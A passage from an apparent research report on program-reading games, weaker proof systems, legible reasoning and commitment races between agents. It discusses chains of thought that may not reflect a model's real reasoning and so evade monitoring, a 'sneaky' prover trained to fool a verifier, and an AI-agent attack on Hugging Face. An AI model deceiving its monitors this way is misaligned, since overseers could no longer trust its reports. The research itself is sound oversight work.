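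Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by having a language model write a readable program that plays the game. The model reads the opponent's program, writes a response, and revises it using feedback from the payoffs and from tests that check whether the code runs. They report that the method works in several simple coordination games and in Level-Based Foraging, where agents on a grid must coordinate to collect food. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (NeurIPS 2025) with first showing that language models can serve as approximate interpreters of each other's programs. That study relied mainly on prompting the models and focused on simple games.

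Playing through a readable program resembles the commitment this report examines. The model can use any reasoning to write the program, but after it submits the program, only the program acts. The other player therefore needs to understand the program but not the model that wrote it. This works only if the model cannot intervene later.

A language model's reading of a program also does not prove how the program will behave. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine the behavior of every program. A language model can interpret almost any program, but it may be wrong, and an opponent could write code to mislead it.

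### Which reasoning did a trained model use?

An agent that wants to rely on a model's conclusions, and not just predict its actions, may need to know how the model reasoned. The evidence developers now use most is the model's *chain of thought*, the text it produces while working on a problem. Levine writes that even the engineers who design these systems often have no other way to understand how they reason. Researchers used chains of thought to investigate the July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

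A chain of thought can reveal reasoning that a model would have been better off hiding, but it cannot show that the model used no other reasoning. A model might reach its decision in some other way and then write out an argument that uses only weak axioms. Levine notes that newer models increasingly reason internally without writing it out, which makes them harder to monitor.

A model that reports a theorem can avoid the problem by supplying a proof that the other agent can check from its own axioms. A decision usually comes with no such proof, so the other agent would need evidence from inside the network. Duclaux and colleagues expect tools from interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, to help identify features that other agents could use to predict a model's behaviour. Levine suggests changing how networks are designed and trained so that they learn the same task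 in a way that is easier for humans to understand. An AI that used such tools to check another AI would also need a reason to trust the tools.

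## What does an agent give up by reasoning weakly, and when does it pay?

An agent that restricts itself to a weaker proof system can no longer prove some truths and needs far longer proofs of others, even when a counterpart can verify the restriction.

### Lost theorems and longer proofs

The hydra theorem, which PA cannot prove without its soundness schema, was one example of a lost truth. An agent whose counterpart reasons in PA has to go lower still, to a fragment of PA, and there it loses theorems about much simpler processes. The fragment IΣ₁ allows induction only for statements of the form "there is an x such that some checkable relation holds". It cannot prove that a program for the Ackermann function always stops. Three rules define this function:

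- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
- A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

PA proves by induction on m that the program stops. The induction is on the statement "for every n, there is a finished computation of A(m, n)", which is too complex for induction in IΣ₁. An agent confined to IΣ₁ can prove the result for any single value of m, but not for all of them at once.

A stronger system can also shorten the proofs of statements that the weaker one does prove. Kurt Gödel announced this speed-up theorem in 1936, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later found a short proof of a general version. Let T be a system with enough arithmetic, α a sentence that T does not prove, and f any computable function, however fast it grows. Then some theorem of T has a proof of n symbols in T plus α, but no proof in T of f(n) symbols or fewer. We can take f to be increasing and argue as follows:

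1. For any sentence ψ, T plus α proves "α or ψ" in little more space than it takes to write ψ, because α is an axiom.
2. Suppose the theorem fails for f. Then whenever T proves "α or ψ", it has a proof shorter than a limit that we can calculate from the length of ψ.
3. A program could therefore decide whether T proves "α or ψ" by checking every text up to that limit.
4. T proves "α or ψ" exactly when T plus "not α" proves ψ. So the program would decide what T plus "not α" proves, which no program can do for a consistent system with enough arithmetic.

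The sentences in this proof are artificial, but the earlier statements about short contradictions are a more natural example. Let n be 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and consider the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. PA+1 proves this in a few thousand symbols, most of which write out n. PA also proves it, but needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0. If ε were 1/10, that would be 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The match between DupocBot and CupodTrollBot depended on a claim of this kind, so proof length can affect whether two programs cooperate.

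### Restricting only what others rely on

The agent doesn't have to accept these losses in all its reasoning. In the earlier notation, A₁ needs the weak system T₃ only for conclusions that it wants A₂ to accept, and it can use its full system T₁ to decide what is worth announcing. If T₁ proves φ, A₁ knows that φ is true and can look for a proof in T₃. If T₃ has none, A₁ doesn't announce φ but can still act on it. A₂ bears most of the loss, because it never hears about φ. A₂ is guaranteed that whatever A₁ announces is true, but not that A₁ announces the truths that matter most to A₂.

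Separating the two kinds of reasoning is harder when A₂ wants to predict an action, because anything that could change the action must then be legible. But an agent can sometimes choose its proof system to suit its opponent. FairBot with PA+1 cooperates with WaitFairBot₀ but not with PrudentBot, and FairBot with PA does the reverse. A program could act like FairBot with PA+1 if it recognises WaitFairBot₀'s code, and like FairBot with PA otherwise. It would get 2 from both opponents, because PrudentBot examines only how the program treats PrudentBot and DefectBot, and the program uses PA in both cases. No modal agent can do this, because it requires reading the opponent's code, and an extra comment in WaitFairBot₀ would be enough to stop the program from recognising it.

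### A test with the standard payoffs

Suppose an agent expects mutual defection, which gives it a payoff of 0. If it weakens its reasoning, it loses c whatever happens, but with probability p both agents cooperate instead, which is worth 2 to it. Its expected payoff is then 2p − c, so weakening its reasoning is worthwhile when 2p exceeds c.

Suppose a FairBot with PA+1 must choose one system for all its opponents, of which 30 per cent are PrudentBots, 10 per cent are WaitFairBot₀s, and the rest are FairBots with PA, which cooperate with it either way. Switching to PA wins over the PrudentBots, so p is 0.3 and the expected gain is 0.6. Switching also loses 2 against each WaitFairBot₀, so the expected loss, c, is 0.2, and the FairBot should switch. With 5 per cent PrudentBots and 20 per cent WaitFairBot₀s, the expected gain would be only 0.1 and the expected loss 0.4, so the FairBot should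 keep PA+1. If all its opponents were FairBots that shared a common core of axioms with it, p would be 0 and switching would bring no gain to offset any loss.

The test applies only if weakening does not expose the agent to exploitation. A FairBot that moves to a weaker sound system meets this condition because it still never finds a false proof of cooperation. But CupodBot's payoff against DefectBot drops from 0 to −1 when it shortens its search. If weakening causes this loss with probability r, it is worthwhile only when 2p exceeds c + r.

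One reader of Mennen's proposal asked how an agent would know whether a weaker reasoner is present. In an open-source game, it can read the other agent's code. In other settings it has to estimate, and p becomes the chance that a weaker reasoner is present multiplied by the chance that the restriction persuades it to cooperate. If these chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 2, weakening is worthwhile only when it reduces the agent's payoff by less than 0.01.

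The agent also has to guess how weak its counterpart is. Suppose an agent that reasons in T+5 thinks its counterpart reasons in T+3 with probability 0.6 and in T+1 with probability 0.4. Either counterpart will cooperate if it can prove the agent's system sound, and its cooperation is worth 2 to the agent. If the agent commits to T+2, only the T+3 reasoner will cooperate, so the expected gain is 1.2, before subtracting what the agent loses by reasoning more weakly. If it commits to T, both will cooperate and the gain is 2. Weakening from T+2 to T is therefore worthwhile if the agent loses less than 0.8 by doing so. The agent could investigate before deciding, but too much investigation can defeat the purpose, as it did in Agent Simulates Predictor.

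### Trusting by degrees

The weaker agent could instead settle for probabilities, so that the stronger one doesn't have to change anything. A logical inductor does this by pricing every sentence each day as if it were a share that pays 1 if the sentence is true. Levine gives its defining condition, which is that no polynomial-time trader with limited possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices.

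Suppose an agent that relies on φ gains 2 if φ is true and loses 1 if φ is false. It should then rely on φ whenever it thinks φ's probability is above 1/3, even if φ comes from a system it could never prove sound. For many everyday decisions, weighing probabilities in this way could replace committing to a weaker system.

Graded trust cannot replace a guarantee. A logical inductor only has to prevent traders from making unlimited profits in the long run, so it can still set a badly wrong price for one crucial sentence, and a hostile counterpart would look for such a sentence. Graded trust also won't persuade a partner like FairBot, which cooperates only when it has a proof that the other agent will cooperate.

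### Handing over something to check

A₁ could also keep reasoning in T₁ and send A₂ a proof of each conclusion in A₂'s system, T₂. Unlike the commitment, this lets A₁ use all of T₂'s axioms. But by the speed-up theorem, a conclusion with a short proof in T₁ may have only enormously long proofs in T₂. Each proof also covers only one conclusion, so it gives A₂ no reason to accept conclusions that A₁ hasn't reached yet.

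The checker does not always need to read a complete proof. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before deciding whether to accept. Suppose the prover claims that two networks of points and lines are truly different, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier can test this as follows:

1. It secretly picks one of the networks at random and shuffles the labels.
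2. It shows the result to the prover and asks which network it came from.
3. If the networks really differ, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are the same up to labels, the prover can only guess, and is right half the time.
4. After 20 correct answers in independent rounds, the chance that a false claim has survived is less than one in a million.

The verifier doesn't need to know how the prover reasons or which axioms it uses, but it must carry out its own part correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that performs every check exactly, which a person reviewing a language model's answer will not do. The paper's model allows the reviewer to make mistakes and does not require the rounds to be independent.

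### What checkable answers cost language models

Researchers have measured what language models lose when they have to give answers that a weaker system can check, but these experiments do not test whether two agents cooperate.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. Rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as this training continued.

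The remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced it. Later verifiers also trained on the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds.

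The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and the contractors became better at judging its work. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the model before training, and much more often correct. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 per cent and the other model's at 80 per cent.

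The size of the verifier mattered too. The method worked with verifiers trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the provers were weak and hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped getting harder to fool. Poorly chosen training settings might explain both failures, but a verifier can also be too weak for the method to work.

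Self-Proving Models, which Amit and colleagues described in 2025, use a fixed, human-written verifier to question the trained model about each answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains that the verifier must be one that no prover can fool, but the model only has to convince it on a good share of typical questions.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by separating the two tasks. They first trained a solver only to get answers right, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions, without changing the answers, so that a smaller verifier could check them. The solver got 57.0 per cent of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 per cent. A model trained on both tasks at once, in a game like the 2024 one, got only 22.3 per cent right.

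This is close to reasoning strongly in private and restricting only what others must rely on. The result is encouraging, but Kim and Lee used small models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that the combined model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of its poor score. A translation can help a verifier check an answer without showing how the solver found it, so it would be little help in predicting what the solver will do next.

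Models not trained for legibility show a weaker version of the same conflict. Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models, gave weaker models the opening part of each trace, and recorded how often they then reached the correct answer. The more accurate a model was, the less its traces tended to help, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for how much its traces helped. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy, ranked first, so a capable model can also write useful traces. Because the 12 models differ in many ways, the correlation does not show how much accuracy any one of them would lose by becoming more legible.

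### Players who cannot count to 100

Game theorists have found that another weakness, limited memory, can make cooperation possible. Suppose two players know that they will play exactly 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither can punish a defection in round 100, so both defect in that round. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in every earlier round.

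Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) shows that players can still cooperate if the complexity of their strategies is limited. The usual model of such a strategy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs only two states.

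With the standard payoffs, a player who always cooperates with tit for tat gets 200 over the 100 rounds. The only way to get more is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, for a total of 201. An automaton needs 100 states to count the rounds and do this. If neither player can have more than 99, two copies of tit for tat are in equilibrium. A player who could secretly add a 100th state would gain a point by defecting at the end, so the limit has to be real, as does a commitment to weaker reasoning.

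*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that the limit can be much looser. In long games, average payoffs close to those of full cooperation are still possible even if both players have enough states to count every round. It is enough for one player's limit on states to grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds.

When the players' interests are directly opposed, the same weakness is a handicap. In repeated matching pennies, a large enough automaton can work out a smaller one's pattern and win almost every round from then on. Neyman shows in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that the larger automaton gains almost nothing in the long run if its number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with the smaller one's. When n is large, 3ⁿ states are enough to beat an automaton with n states almost every round. Neyman leaves open how much the larger automaton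 gains at sizes between these two.

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet find that limited reasoning can both help and hurt an automaton that plays a repeated game against an unlimited opponent. The opponent has a strategy that is best against every automaton, which makes it predictable, so the automaton can sometimes "blackmail" it. In a zero-sum game, the opponent can hold the automaton's long-run payoff down to the most the automaton could have guaranteed itself.

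### Being thought the cleverer player

People may also gain from seeming less sophisticated. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2022) studied this in *Coordination and Sophistication* using Battle of the Sexes, a game like the earlier one about the Italian and Thai restaurants. Both players get nothing unless they choose the same place, in which case one gets their favourite and the other gets less.

In their model, each player wavers between insisting on their favourite outcome and conceding, and stops when another step of thought could not gain them enough to justify the effort. Players have more to gain from further thought when they plan to concede than when they plan to insist, so if the favourite is valuable enough, they tend to stop thinking while planning to insist. A player who believes the other stops thinking sooner expects them to insist, and so concedes.

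The experiment, at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in 2022, had 183 participants. They took a test of strategic reasoning, and the researchers told 106 of them that their score was High and 43 that it was Low. The other 34 received no label and played separately. Labelled participants played against both High and Low opponents, without learning the results between games. If two players agreed on one player's favourite option, that player earned 51 or 70, depending on the version of the game, and the other earned 50. The table shows how often players insisted on their favourite.

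| Player and opponent | Favourite pays 51 | Favourite pays 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **High against High** | 54% | 68% |
| **High against Low** | 35% | 37% |
| **Low against Low** | 53% | 60% |
| **Low against High** | 63% | 60% |

High players conceded significantly more often to Low players than to each other. How often Low players conceded did not differ significantly by opponent, as the model predicts. At the higher stakes, these rates imply that when a High player meets a Low player, the Low player earns about 34 on average and the High player about 29. Both earn more than they would against an opponent with their own label, because they coordinate more often. Two High players average about 26 each, and two Low players just under 29.

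The evidence that sophistication helps in other games is weaker. Alaoui and colleagues also used a game in which the model predicts that High players will insist more against Low players. In the version to which this prediction applies, High players insisted 25 per cent of the time against Low players and 23 per cent against other High players, which was not a significant difference. The difference was significant only in a version for which the model makes no prediction. These results count against the idea that the player who seems less sophisticated always gets their way, but they hardly confirm the model's account of when sophistication helps. In a Stag Hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome, the opponent's label had no significant effect at the 5 per cent level.

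### Races to commit

If the player who stops thinking first can get the better deal, agents may compete to stop first. In the earlier game, where two players write numbers that must not add up to more than 10, a player who commits to 9 before looking at the other player can expect a reply of 1. If both players commit to 9 this way, they both get nothing.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and so do not care whether a threat grew out of past malice. He warns that such agents want to commit as early as possible, and that commitments made too early can end in disaster. Learning about the other player, though normally useful, can lead an agent to give way in this situation.

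Committing to a weaker proof system is also an early decision, but it need not have this effect. The Predictor that adopts a weak system still waits to see what the Agent will do before it fills the box. It has committed only to how it will reason, whereas a player who commits to writing 9 has fixed its response. The danger returns if an agent restricts its reasoning to avoid noticing that the other player has refused to give way.

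Some researchers expect any sufficiently capable AI to see the trap and avoid it. Others reply that skill at single-agent problems may not carry over to problems with several agents, and that an AI may make its first commitments before it is capable enough. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could resist pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. In notes added in April 2025, it concedes a possibly fatal flaw and claims only that the solution can keep a small conflict between commitments from growing into a disaster.

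The number game shows how an agent might limit the damage from such a conflict. Suppose one player regards 5 each as fair and the other has committed to 6. If the first always writes 5, both get nothing. If it writes 4 with probability 0.8 and 5 otherwise, it averages 3.2 and the other averages 4.8. The other would have got 5 by asking for an equal share, so it gains nothing by demanding more, and together they still average 8 of the 10 available. But the first player has to work out this response before it commits, and the race to commit first discourages it from doing so.

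Another proposal makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period. Each agent then considers what the others have done and decides whether to make its own commitment binding. This gives agents time to discover that their commitments clash, but it could start new races over the final decision. It also works only if all the agents accept the delay before any of them commits irrevocably.
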